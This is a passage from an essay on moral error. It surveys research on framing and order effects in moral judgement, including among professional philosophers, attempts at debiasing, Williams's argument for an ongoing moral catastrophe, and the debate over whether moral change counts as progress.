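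If outsiders chose how to idealise Justine, they might, for example, give her a deep reverence for authority and produce someone whose values she finds alien. To avoid this, Herman adapts an idea from the philosopher Connie Rosati. The idealised agent gets only the qualities that the actual agent would consider morally authoritative under "ordinary optimal conditions", roughly when she is thinking well by everyday standards.

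This leaves a lot unspecified. Herman is confident that the idealised agent should know the relevant non-moral facts, but leaves open whether she should also be calm, for example, since calm might weaken the passions behind her moral views. Preferences can also form a loop, as when someone ranks avoiding harm above liberty, liberty above fairness, and fairness above avoiding harm. Different ways of making these preferences coherent lead to different idealised people. Finally, nobody has worked out how to measure what an idealised person would want, and a psychologist would need that measurement before counting anyone's errors.

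Subjective moral errors also differ from normative mistakes. Justine's mistake about Iona is factual. Caligula may commit no subjective moral error when he tortures someone, because cruelty is his morality and he would not consider any softer quality authoritative. Herman accepts this limit. He says we can be interested in how well people live up to their own morality without believing that it is correct, just as we can ask how much a policy increases happiness without being utilitarians.

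### How far irrelevant features move moral judgements

Most psychologists have managed without a definition like Herman's by using invariance tests, in which they vary the wording of a case or the order in which people read several cases. Philosophers often call any resulting change in judgement a framing effect.

Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, describes an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron about a man selling a car. He knows that a third of the cars made that year break down at 50,000 miles, and lies about this to the buyer. The buyer is a stranger in one version and a friend in another. Of the people who read about the stranger first, 88% thought it was worse to lie to the friend, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. The order of the stories shouldn't affect whether friendship makes a lie worse.

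The largest summary of this research, *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. It covers one type of framing, in which people read about the same results as either gains or losses, as in the disease problem. In experiments where each person saw only one version, the average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.50. For a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, this is roughly the difference between 60% and 40% answering yes.

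That average is probably too high, because small studies with weak results were missing from the published record and many published studies fell just inside the usual limit for statistical significance. When McDonald and colleagues estimated what the missing studies would have shown, the effect fell to 0.22, or roughly 55% against 45%. Such corrections are educated guesses, but they suggest that the wording of a case has a real and fairly small effect.

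The evidence is also less varied than the number of experiments suggests. Of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues compared by type of scenario, 207 came from the disease problem or close copies of it. Demaree-Cotton left the original problem out of her own survey because it asks people to choose a programme rather than say what is morally right. Claims about other irrelevant influences have held up less well. According to McDonald and colleagues, a review by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) found that bad smells and cleaning products affect moral judgement less than many psychologists had claimed.

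### Whether the effects are small enough to live with

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of McDonald's co-authors, has argued that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable, so we should not trust an intuition unless we can support it with other beliefs. Demaree-Cotton replies that reliability depends on how likely a frame is to determine someone's judgement, so the existence of framing effects does not show that moral intuitions are unreliable.

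She estimates this likelihood by comparing groups. Suppose 90% of people call an act right when they read one version, and 20% do when they read the other. The difference is 70 percentage points, so she infers that about 70% of people would have changed their answer if they had read the other version. In the studies she collected, the difference averaged about 20 points even when she counted only the statistically significant effects, so she estimates that about 80% of these judgements would have stayed the same. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is unjustified if it has a 45% chance of being wrong, and 20% is well below that.

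She also thinks her figure exaggerates the problem. Most of the studies used strange dilemmas on which people have no firm opinion, and research outside ethics suggests that framing has less effect on strongly held attitudes. Three of the four largest effects came from one study with only twenty-five people in each group. She concedes that she doesn't have a very strong sense of how much unreliability is too much.

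McDonald and colleagues object to her inference from groups to individuals. A difference between groups shows only the smallest share of people whose answers could depend on the version they read, not the actual share. Suppose 60% of people call an act right in one version and 40% in the other. This could happen if 20% would approve only of the first version and nobody would approve only of the second. It could also happen if 35% would approve only of the first and 15% only of the second, in which case half of all the people would answer differently depending on the version.

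To find out, researchers have to show both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four kinds of framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of moral judgements. Their design may also help answer a question Demaree-Cotton leaves open, which is whether framing that determines 20% of judgements affects everyone occasionally or a fifth of people every time. An agent who wants to know whether she can trust her own judgement would much prefer the first possibility.

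A more basic problem with calling these judgements 80% reliable is that the figure measures stability, not accuracy. Suppose the frame determines the answers of 20 people out of 100, and each of them is equally likely to see either version. About 10 of them will answer wrongly, whichever answer is right. The other 80 would give the same answer in both versions, but that answer could be wrong, so the total number of wrong answers could be anywhere from about 10 to 90. Demaree-Cotton has a good reply to Sinnott-Armstrong, because evidence of instability does not show that most intuitions are mistaken, but it does not show that most are correct either.

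Real cases may also contain several irrelevant features. If three features each had an independent 20% chance of determining a judge's verdict, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Demaree-Cotton points out that nobody had studied how such influences combine, so the true figure could be much lower. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) adds that framing can change the strength of an intuition without reversing it. This matters to anyone who resolves a conflict between two judgements by giving up the one she feels less sure of.

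Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses a study in which framing did not affect people's intuitions about whether a feature of a case is morally relevant. This result is more encouraging for the judge, because her test for the influence of fame depends on this kind of intuition. If her belief that fame is irrelevant is steadier than her sense of how long a burglar should spend in prison, it makes sense to use that belief to check the sentences she gives.

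### Whether philosophers do better

Moral philosophers spend their careers thinking about cases and principles, so one might expect them to resist irrelevant influences. Psychologists have tested whether they do, mostly with the trolley problem. In the Switch version, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the Push version, you can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. Many people think it is all right to divert the boxcar but wrong to push the man.

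A common defence of this distinction is the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers, other academics and non-academics several pairs of cases in different orders. The order affected all three groups' judgements about equally. It also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers accepted. Of those who saw Switch before Push, 62% later endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first.

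Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"*, reports a larger difference when the orders of two pairs of cases pushed philosophers in the same direction, with 70% endorsing the doctrine after one ordering and 28% after the other. He suggests that some philosophers judge the cases under influences they are unaware of, and then choose a principle to fit their judgements. Fitting principles to cases, which a particularist could say philosophers ought to do, is a good method only if the judgements about the cases are worth fitting, and here those judgements depended partly on the order in which the cases were presented.

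The effect on principles did not reappear in a second study. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The philosophers endorsed the doctrine at about the same rate whether they saw Switch first (59%) or second (62%). But only 66 philosophers saw roughly what those in the original study had seen, so the failure to replicate is not decisive.

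The effect on judgements about cases did reappear. Everyone saw Switch and one other case, either Push or Drop, in which you pull a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path through a trapdoor. They rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 in the middle. These were the average ratings for everyone in the study:

| Case | When seen first | When seen second |
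|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

People who saw Switch first thought that diverting the boxcar was slightly good, and people who saw it second thought it was slightly bad. The philosophers were about as susceptible to this order effect as the other academics. They also did no better on versions of the disease problem. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when they read about deaths and 32% when they read about lives saved, compared with 83% and 43% of the other academics.

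Familiarity with these problems, expertise on them, and having a stable opinion beforehand made no detectable difference. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, a bigger shift than other philosophers showed. The specialists were few, so this may be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that they are less affected by the order.

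*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) compared expert ethicists with laypeople on five kinds of framing. In one case, a man on a pier can save five swimmers by luring a shark away, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Laypeople were more likely to agree that he should do it if the question mentioned the swimmers being saved than if it mentioned the fisherman being killed. This wording had no significant effect on the ethicists, but the framing of a moral version of the disease problem did affect them. Across all five cases, framing had a somewhat smaller effect on ethicists than on laypeople, though the difference was not statistically significant.

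The ethicists' advantage in the shark case is also uncertain. Horvath and Wiegmann ran several tests without adjusting for the chance that one would be significant by luck. Wiegmann has said that the laypeople's result would not be significant after the adjustment, although he expects it to replicate.

Another of the five effects did not appear in either group. Earlier research had found that people's answers depended on whether a dilemma was about "you" or about someone else. In a 2013 experiment, either "you" or a man called Jim could save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among non-philosophers, 19% said that "you" were obliged to shoot and 53% said that Jim was. Among philosophers, the figures were 36% and 9%, a shift in the opposite direction. Horvath and Wiegmann suspect that neither philosophers nor laypeople show this effect. Someone who had trained herself to resist this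 bias may have been correcting an error she did not make.

### Attempts to improve moral judgement

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested the most obvious remedy, thinking harder. They told half of their participants to consider arguments on both sides and different ways of describing each case, and prevented them from answering for fifteen seconds. These participants took about twice as long over the trolley cases as the others did. Reflection did change their judgements, since 39% of them rated the two trolley cases equally, compared with 54% of the others. Yet the order of the cases and the wording of the options influenced them just as much.

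Another remedy is to judge two cases together. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2018), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, At Least Do It Right*, compared people who considered the trolley problem and its footbridge version (the Push case) separately with people who considered them side by side. The side-by-side group was more consistent. Greater consistency is an improvement if the same verdict is right for both cases, but defenders of the doctrine of double effect deny that it is. Even if it is, a person can become consistent by approving of both acts or by condemning both.

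In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second study, 24% of people rated Push and Switch equally when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first. Most of the extra consistency came from people who condemned the push and then felt they should condemn the switch as well. A desire to be consistent may therefore partly cause this order effect. When a reader asked whether warning philosophers about order effects would help, Schwitzgebel answered that a warning might make them try harder to be consistent and so strengthen the effect.

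A third approach uses the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which you choose without knowing which of the affected people you will be. *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with 6,261 participants. Some people first considered what they would want if they could turn out to be anyone in a dilemma, then judged an ordinary version of it. They were more likely than others to favour the option that did the most good overall. For example, they were more likely to give real money to a more effective charity.

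Whether they judged better depends on moral theory. If you have an equal chance of being any of the six people in the Push case, you will survive with probability 5/6 if someone pushes the man and 1/6 if nobody does. The exercise therefore favours pushing from the start. A critic will say that it leaves out why pushing is wrong, which is that the man is used as a tool. Even philosophers who accept the veil disagree about which theory it supports, since John Harsanyi used it to defend utilitarianism and John Rawls to argue for a rival theory.

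A later experiment is better evidence of improvement because it involves an influence that few people would defend. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias in Resource Allocation During the COVID-19 Crisis*, asked participants whether hospitals short of ventilators should give priority to younger patients. Older participants tended to oppose this. After imagining that they did not know whether they were young or old, they tended to support it, and the self-serving pattern disappeared. The result held in two studies, of 414 and 1,276 people. If a participant's own age is irrelevant to what hospitals should do, the exercise removed a real bias. But it moved older people towards a policy that some critics consider unfair to the old, and the experiment cannot show that this policy is right.

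Teaching can change behaviour as well as opinions. For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 university students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each group read an article and spent fifty minutes discussing it. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

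The same researchers found a similar drop in a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), in which half the students also watched footage of factory farms. The footage made no detectable difference to students' opinions, but it may have increased the drop in meat purchases. Because the researchers measured what students bought rather than relying on what they said, this is unusually good evidence that moral teaching can affect conduct. But the purchase records can't show whether the change was an improvement, because the students had read an argument for vegetarianism and could have bought less meat even if a skilful article had misled them.

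### Where the comparison with cognitive biases breaks down

Some moral errors resemble cognitive biases. Order and wording shift moral judgements in predictable directions, and researchers can identify and measure these influences. Most people agree that order and wording should not matter, so by Herman's definition someone whose verdict depends on them has probably made an error by their own standards. The ventilator experiment suggests that people can correct at least one such influence, although thinking hard about a case is evidently not enough to correct them all.

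The experiments on framing do not show which moral verdict is right, just as the disease problem did not show which programme was better. But psychologists also have forecasts that they can score against later events, and problems like Linda's, where everyone who understands the rule can agree on the answer. People do not agree to the same extent on any moral theory.

Without a shared standard, people cannot agree on whether the number of errors has gone up or down. The participants whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman told to reflect were less likely to rate the two trolley cases equally. Someone who thinks that only the number of deaths matters will say that reflection increased the number of errors, while a defender of double effect will say that it reduced them. Both can accept every figure in the study, so a larger sample would not settle their disagreement.

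This also limits what training could do for the judge. The games that reduced cognitive biases worked partly by showing players how biased they had been. A similar programme could show her that she adds three months to a burglar's sentence when his victims are famous. But to show her that all her sentences are too long, its designers would first have to decide what burglars deserve.

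## What past moral mistakes imply about present ones

Two hundred years ago, English judges could sentence people to death for theft. If a judge did so in every similar case, he would not have discovered a mistake by comparing his cases, and most of his colleagues would have told him he was doing his duty. A judge today thinks he was wrong, and she has to consider whether people two hundred years from now will think the same of her.

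### The record of other societies

Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that present-day society is probably committing a moral catastrophe. By this he means serious wrongdoing that affects millions of people and for which many members of the society share the blame. The harm must be closer to death or slavery than to an insult. The blame for American slavery, for example, extended to people who merely bought what slaves produced.

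Williams assumes moral realism because he is writing for other realists. He holds that even if some Nazis sincerely believed they were improving the human condition, their sincerity could not make their lives a moral success. This point does not require realism, since every theory of moral error discussed above except simple relativism allows sincere people to be wrong. But the number of past mistakes depends on the theory. If what is right for each person is determined by that person's own values, some slave-owners may have made no moral mistake.

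Williams's first argument is inductive. Nearly every society we know of oppressed people for their race, sex, religion or parentage, exploited foreigners, or tortured prisoners as a matter of course. Many of the people responsible were proud of their values. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still kept slaves and crucified people. Williams thinks we are in much the same position, since we can see how far our values have come but not how far they still have to go. He expects the first generation that gets everything right to have parents who got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

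Williams admits that he is not a historian and that his belief in the sincerity of past wrongdoers is largely an impression. His list of wrongs is hard to dispute, but it relies on our present moral beliefs, so it cannot give us a reason to discard all of those beliefs at once.

Williams's list is also made up of societies, not individual beliefs. A society with a thousand moral beliefs, ten of them monstrous, would be on it even if the other 990 were true. So the induction gives the judge strong reason to suspect that something she does is wrong, but very little reason to doubt that a particular burglar deserved his sentence. It does more to undermine confidence that later inquiry will find no errors, because later inquiry is how we learned about the errors on the list.

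### Fifteen practices

The judge might reply that she is not a society and already opposes much of what her own society does. Williams anticipates this reply and asks readers to imagine that all their favourite causes have won. He argues that a catastrophe would still be likely because there are so many ways to go wrong. People may be mistaken about who matters morally, what harms them, how binding promises are, how to share wealth, how severely to punish, or what they owe to the distant poor and to future generations.

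Societies can err in opposite directions on many of these questions. If a fetus has the same right to life as an adult, Williams says, the United States has tolerated the equivalent of about a million murders a year for decades. If consciousness is what matters, killing a hundred million pigs a year may be a catastrophe. If neither fetuses nor pigs matter, about a million women a year make great sacrifices to continue accidental pregnancies, presumably because their culture has wrongly taught them that they should.

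His second argument turns this variety into a calculation like the one about the judge's three hundred sentences. Suppose someone is 95% confident, for each of fifteen practices, that it is not catastrophically wrong. If the fifteen possible errors are independent, she should be only 0.95^15, or about 46%, confident that none of the practices is. The calculation is correct, but the answer depends heavily on how the errors are related:

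| How the fifteen errors are related | Chance that there are none |
|---|---|
| They always occur together | 95% |
| They are independent | 46% |
| No two can occur together | 25% |

If the errors exclude one another, their chances add up to 75% (15 × 5%). Every other relation gives a total chance between 25% and 95%. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.75 in every row, so here too clustering makes a clean record more likely and a bad record worse.

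Williams thinks 46% is too generous, partly because many of the errors exclude one another. For example, a society cannot punish the same criminals too harshly and too leniently. But other errors tend to occur together. Someone who is wrong about whether animal suffering matters will probably be wrong about farming, fishing and laboratory experiments too. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 46%.

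The starting figure matters just as much. Someone who is 99% confident about each practice can be between 85% and 99% confident about all fifteen, however the errors are related. Williams would answer that few people are entitled to 99% confidence on such disputed questions, that the real list is much longer than fifteen, and that it includes errors nobody has thought of. His example of a possibility that his readers have probably never considered is that each human brain might contain a second, subordinate mind that cannot communicate. This is far-fetched, but people might well think the same of a real blind spot of their own.

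Williams counts catastrophes that come from false factual beliefs as well as false moral ones. A country could, for example, imprison too many people only because it was wrong about what deters crime. That would not be a normative mistake, so the chance of a grave normative mistake is somewhat lower than the chance of a catastrophe.

### The preface paradox

Williams's calculation is an example of a more general puzzle. An author believes every sentence in her book, but writes in the preface that the book must contain some mistakes. This seems sensible and modest, yet she also seems to have contradicted herself, because the preface is wrong if every sentence is true.

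Roush, in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, resolves the puzzle by treating belief as a matter of degree. If the author is 95% confident of each claim and the claims are independent, she should be about 86% confident that three of them are all true, but only about 5% confident that fifty-nine are. Her high confidence in each claim is therefore consistent with her low confidence in the whole book, and even requires it. The judge can likewise stand by each of her sentences and still believe that some of them are wrong. Williams's second argument therefore lowers only her confidence that none of her acts is wrong. It cannot lower her confidence in any single act, because it takes that confidence as a premise.

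Roush distinguishes the author's admission, "At least one of these claims is false," from a more serious one, "When I feel this sure, I am right only 70% of the time." The second is about the author rather than the subject of the book. If she learns that it is true, she should become less sure of every claim in the book, because her confidence should match how often she is right. This match is called calibration. People want it in an eyewitness because the witness's certainty helps a jury only if it goes with accuracy. A critic who wants the judge to doubt a particular sentence needs evidence about how often judgements of that kind are wrong.

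### Intuitions as noisy data

Nicholas Beckstead offers evidence of this kind in his thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. According to *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics* (Sevilla, 2019), he compares moral intuitions to noisy measurements and moral theories to the curves a scientist might draw through them. A point far from a curve is strong evidence against that curve if the instrument is accurate, but if the instrument is poor, the scientist should rely more on what she already had reason to believe, such as that a simple curve is more likely than a complicated one.

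Suppose the judge is 80% sure that only harm and intent affect what offenders deserve. She then hears the case of an old man who stole some money fifty years ago, and feels strongly that he deserves less than a young man who did the same thing last week. Suppose she would have this feeling 90% of the time if her theory were false. If she would have it only 10% of the time if her theory were true, Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence) reduces her confidence in the theory to 31%. If her feelings are so unreliable that she would have it 40% of the time even if the theory were true, her confidence falls only to 64%.

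Beckstead's evidence that moral intuitions are unreliable comes from history, from psychological research on bias, and from contradictions between judgements that philosophers are very sure of. One of these is Derek Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, which compares three imaginary worlds (the numbers are only for illustration):

- World A has a billion people with excellent lives, at a welfare level of 100.
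- World A+ has the same billion people at 100, and another billion at 40, whose lives are still well worth living.
- World B has two billion people, all at 75.

A+ does not seem worse than A, since it only adds people who are glad to be alive. B seems better than A+, because it is more equal and people are better off on average. So B should not be worse than A. But many people think it is, and repeating the steps leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, which they think is far worse. At least one of these judgements must be wrong, unless "better than" is not transitive. Beckstead adds that a handful of philosophers found most of the known results like this, so there are probably many more to find. This gives the judge another reason to expect later inquiry to show that she is mistaken.

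Beckstead argues that being better informed than people in the past may not correct our moral judgements, because emotion often produces a judgement and people look for reasons afterwards. In reply to the suggestion that philosophers are more careful, he points out that Aristotle defended slavery.

Beckstead concludes that a single counterexample should rarely defeat a moral theory that does well otherwise, though several different kinds of counterexample may. This is a problem for Chisholm's particularist, who builds a criterion to fit the cases. But the beliefs Beckstead wants us to rely on instead include hunches about which theories are plausible, and these may be biased too. A citizen of ancient Athens might have had a strong hunch that some people are slaves by nature. Nobody knows how noisy moral intuitions are, because the experiments on framing measured only their stability. Beckstead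 gives the judge good reason to be less sure of a sentence that rests on one strong feeling, but he cannot tell her how much less sure to be.

### Why so many others went wrong

Even a person who is right about slavery may find it hard to explain why she is right when so many people were wrong. Nicholas Smyth argues in *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error* that she must be able to explain this if she claims to have moral knowledge.

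He imagines Suzy, who sees a stick in an aquarium and believes that it is bent. When asked why anyone should trust her, she cites human eyesight. If one person in a thousand disagrees, she need not worry, because people with good eyesight sometimes make mistakes. But suppose ten thousand people with normal eyesight say that the stick is straight. Suzy can no longer rely on eyesight alone, because they have it too, so she needs to find something that worked in her case and failed in theirs. Similarly, if the judge says that she knows through reason or conscience that slavery is wrong, she has to explain why people with the same faculties accepted it for thousands of years. Arithmetic does not raise this problem, because it is very hard to find a culture that understood numbers but got most of its arithmetic wrong.

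Smyth rejects any explanation of past moral errors that applies equally to us or covers too few of them. One popular explanation is that people in the past had false factual beliefs, for instance about women's intelligence. He replies that such beliefs often come after the moral view they are supposed to support. Someone who says we should exterminate cockroaches because they spread disease will probably still want them dead if you prove that they don't. Some past hatreds also rested on beliefs that were largely true. One history he cites traces medieval hostility to Islam to envy of its real military and cultural success.

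Self-interest, class and religion explain much more about past moral mistakes, but there is little evidence that we have escaped them. Modern belief in equality, for example, was strongly influenced by the religious idea that all souls are equal before God. People in the past were also not plainly less consistent than we are. Someone who would rescue a child drowning nearby but not feed one starving far away can make his views consistent by holding that distance matters, and many societies did think that strangers counted for less. The philosopher W. D. Ross said that earlier generations lacked moral maturity, but unless we can say what maturity is, this only repeats that they were wrong.

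Smyth hopes for a better explanation, but he may be asking too much of a single one, because different errors can have different causes. Slave-owners had a fortune at stake in believing slavery just, whereas few people today gain much from believing it unjust. This doesn't explain why people who owned no slaves accepted slavery, but it does distinguish us from some of those who got it wrong. The judge can check whether she has a similar stake in her own beliefs. She has a strong motive to believe that her sentences were about right, because if they were far too long she has wronged hundreds of people, but she has no such motive to believe that slavery was wrong.

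Without a theory of error that explains why other people's moral beliefs were wrong, an agent cannot show that her own are reliable. This mainly undermines her claim to know that she knows. Smyth thinks she may then have no right to call her beliefs knowledge at all. On Chisholm's view, she may still know that slavery is wrong even if she cannot prove to a doubter that her moral beliefs are reliable.

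### Whether moral methods have changed enough

A similar argument about science, known as the pessimistic induction, is that most past scientific theories turned out to be false, so present ones probably are too. Roush replies that our predecessors' failures count against us only if we form our beliefs in relevantly the same way they did.

She uses Bertrand Russell's joke about a man who jumps from the top of a sixty-storey building and says "So far, so good" as he passes the fortieth floor. He is generalising from twenty floors of painless falling. Someone who also considers what usually happens to falling objects will reach a better conclusion. This second method includes the first and adds a check, so it catches every mistake the first one does and can catch others. In the same way, scientists have added control groups, random assignment and modern statistics to simple observation.

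A pessimist will point out that earlier scientists also had newer methods than their predecessors and were still wrong. Roush answers that the change in methods broke the induction for them as well, so nobody could have inferred their failure from the failures before them. This is true but not very reassuring, since they did fail. She adds, more helpfully, that a method has to change in the right way. If scientists reached a new theory by the same methods that produced its discarded predecessor, they should not be much more confident in the new one.

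The judge can catch some mistakes that a judge in 1800 could not. She can ask a clerk to vary the victims' fame, compare thousands of sentences on a computer, and read research on what prison does to people. These methods can help her find false beliefs about the facts and judgements influenced by irrelevant features. But she must already know which features are irrelevant. If a slave-owner believed that race settled who could be a slave, an experiment showing that race affected his judgements would not have troubled him. To argue with him about that belief, we would compare cases and principles, as Aristotle could have done.

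A deeper change may be that members of groups once enslaved or silenced can now object publicly to how they are treated, which brings in evidence that slave-owners could easily avoid hearing. But animals and people not yet born, both on Williams's list of those we may be wronging, cannot object. Changes of method therefore weaken his induction for some kinds of mistake but barely affect it for others.

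Roush also places the burden of proof on the pessimist, because her scientist starts with good evidence for a particular theory and none against it. The judge is in a weaker position, since she has already found some of her own mistakes.

### Beliefs that seem too certain to doubt

The judge may reply to all these arguments that she is more certain that slavery is wrong than of any philosophical premise. This type of reply comes from G. E. Moore, who claimed to prove that the external world exists by holding up his hands. He was more certain that he had hands than that any sceptic's argument was sound.

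McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, examines whether the reply works in ethics. Confidence alone cannot be enough, because people can be very confident through wishful thinking. He treats it as one of five signs that a belief has good evidence behind it, and compares Moore's belief with a moral one:

| Sign | "I have hands" | "Torturing children for fun is wrong" |
|---|---|---|
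| Confidence | Very high | Very high |
| Agreement outside philosophy | Nearly total | Wide, though some people doubt all morality |
| What else we must give up with it | Most beliefs about the world | Mainly moral beliefs |
| Whether doubting it threatens science and everyday reasoning | Yes | Hardly |
| Whether there are credible debunking arguments | No | Many |

The last row worries McPherson most. Emotion, self-interest and pressure from powerful people all affect moral beliefs, and each could explain why a belief seems certain when it is false. He claims only that these debunking explanations are credible enough to count, not that they succeed. He also describes someone who raps a brick and declares that physics must be wrong to call it mostly empty space, even though the evidence outweighs that person's certainty. He concludes that Moore's reply is much weaker in ethics, although it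 may still defeat a poor argument.

His target is error theory, the view that nothing is really right or wrong. Williams does not hold that view. He agrees that slavery is wrong, and his induction depends on it. To answer him in Moore's way, the judge would have to be more certain that her society commits no grave wrongs than she is of his premises. By the same signs, this belief is weak, since few people share it, she could give it up without changing much else, and she has an obvious motive for holding it. Moore's reply can help protect her confidence that a particular act is right or wrong, but not her confidence in a whole record.

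### Standing firm against millions

She must also decide how much to worry that other people disagree with her. Fritz and McPherson, in *Moral Steadfastness and Metaethics*, argue that it is often rational to keep one's confidence in a disputed moral belief. Chamberlain, in *Moral realism, quasi-realism and moral steadfastness*, discusses two of their examples. If you work out that an 18% tip on a $45 bill is $8.10 and your friends all say $8.20, you should be less sure of your answer. But if you believe that homosexuality is permissible, learning that millions of people disagree, even when they have the same facts as you, does not seem to be a reason to doubt it.

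Chamberlain thinks quasi-realism can explain the difference. We can hardly make sense of someone who accepts all the evidence that the Earth is round and still thinks it is flat, unless we assume she shares our standards of reasoning and has misapplied them. If millions of people did this, we would have to wonder whether we were the ones misapplying them. But we can easily make sense of someone who knows that homosexuality is harmless and condemns it anyway, because he does not care about what we care about. If we have good reason to think his moral standard is defective, the number of people who share it is not evidence against us.

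A defender of slavery in 1750 could have dismissed abolitionists in this way. Chamberlain accepts that people can hold false moral beliefs that would survive any amount of reflection, and that we can judge other people's standards only by our own. His argument may show that the judge is entitled to keep a belief, but it cannot rule out that her own standard is the defective one.

The argument also applies best to views she finds repugnant. Her colleague who thinks remorse should not shorten a sentence agrees with her about most other things, and she has no reason to think his standard is defective. His disagreement should make her less sure, as Anne's did for Vavova.

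### Preparing to be wrong

If some present practice is probably a catastrophe and nobody knows which, people cannot just stop it. They can guard against particular risks, for example by giving up meat in case animals matter. But Williams points out that this does not work when both options are dangerous. A country that fights fewer foreign wars may cause less unjustified bloodshed but abandon more people to tyrants.

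Williams recommends preparing for mistakes in general. Societies should treat moral inquiry, and the science needed to apply it, as an urgent priority that could justify sacrifices on the scale of a war. They should save money to change their practices and compensate the victims. They should also keep their laws easy to change. In 1861 the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which, if the states had ratified it, would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery. Williams thinks that even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, because they might have been wrong. The judge could follow the same advice by recording her reasons, supporting reviews of old sentences, and avoiding irreversible punishments.

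Williams concedes that extreme measures taken for the sake of progress might need reversing later. His advice also assumes that moral inquiry tends to lead people towards the right answers rather than merely replacing one set of mistakes with another.

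## Whether moral change shows progress towards a standard

History offers some support for Williams's assumption that moral inquiry leads people towards the right answers. English judges no longer hang thieves, slavery is illegal in every country, and women can vote almost everywhere. If these changes are progress towards a standard that nobody can fully state, the judge has some reason to hope that her own corrections are progress too. But the people who call these changes progress already hold the values the changes led to.

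### The view from the present

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, imagines a sceptic who says that anyone who accepts the mainstream values of her own time will think them closer to correct than earlier ones. This is nearly true by definition. Someone raised with the warrior values of ancient Sparta, or on a Virginia plantation before the Civil War, would think that we have gone wrong.

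Some arithmetic shows how convincing the illusion can be. Suppose we describe a society's values with 26 numbers, and each number moves up or down by 0.1 at random every century. Nothing guides the changes. Now measure how far the society's past values were from its present ones. Each century adds an average of 26 × 0.1² = 0.26 to the square of the distance, so the typical distance n centuries ago is √(0.26n):

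| Centuries ago | Typical distance from present values |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 |

Someone who treats present values as correct will see the moral changes of the past thousand years as improvement that ends in perfection. Someone who lived five centuries ago could have judged the history before her in the same way, by her own values, and she would regard the changes since then as decline.

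The judge's career raises the same problem. By her present views, her earliest sentences are the worst and her latest are the best, but they would look that way even if her views had changed without getting closer to the standard.

*Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, mentions the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Alasdair MacIntyre, who thought that modern moral thinking had lost the foundations it once had. But they judged history by different values, as the sceptic would expect. To answer the sceptic, we could try to judge past changes by only some of today's values, or look for signs of progress in the pattern of the changes.

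### Knowing what is better without knowing what is best

The philosopher Dale Jamieson says that moral progress, in a minimal sense, occurs when a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one. This definition requires comparing the two states but not describing the ideal.

Suppose the judge thinks a burglar might deserve six, twelve or eighteen months in prison but can't tell which. A year in prison is much closer than hanging to any of these, so replacing the gallows with prison was an improvement whichever is right. Cutting the usual term from eighteen months to six would be an improvement if he deserves six months, but a change for the worse if he deserves eighteen. Her knowledge gives her a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options but not others. Jamieson later proposed something similar for whole societies. *Moral Judgement and Moral Progress* (Klenk and Sauer 2021)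 describes him as measuring progress by actions and states of affairs that every moral theory counts as good.

This method reduces the circularity but does not remove it. The judge has to assume only that the right answer is among those she takes seriously, not that all her present values are correct. But a judge in 1800 took seriously the view that thieves deserve to die, and on that view the end of hanging was a step backwards.

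Each of the judge's practices could also improve on the one it replaced and still be badly wrong. If she has become fairer to burglars but harsher to fraudsters, she may not be able to say whether her record has improved overall. Sauer and colleagues report that many writers accept claims of progress only about a particular practice in a particular society, partly because progress in one area can cause losses in another.

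### Progress as solving problems

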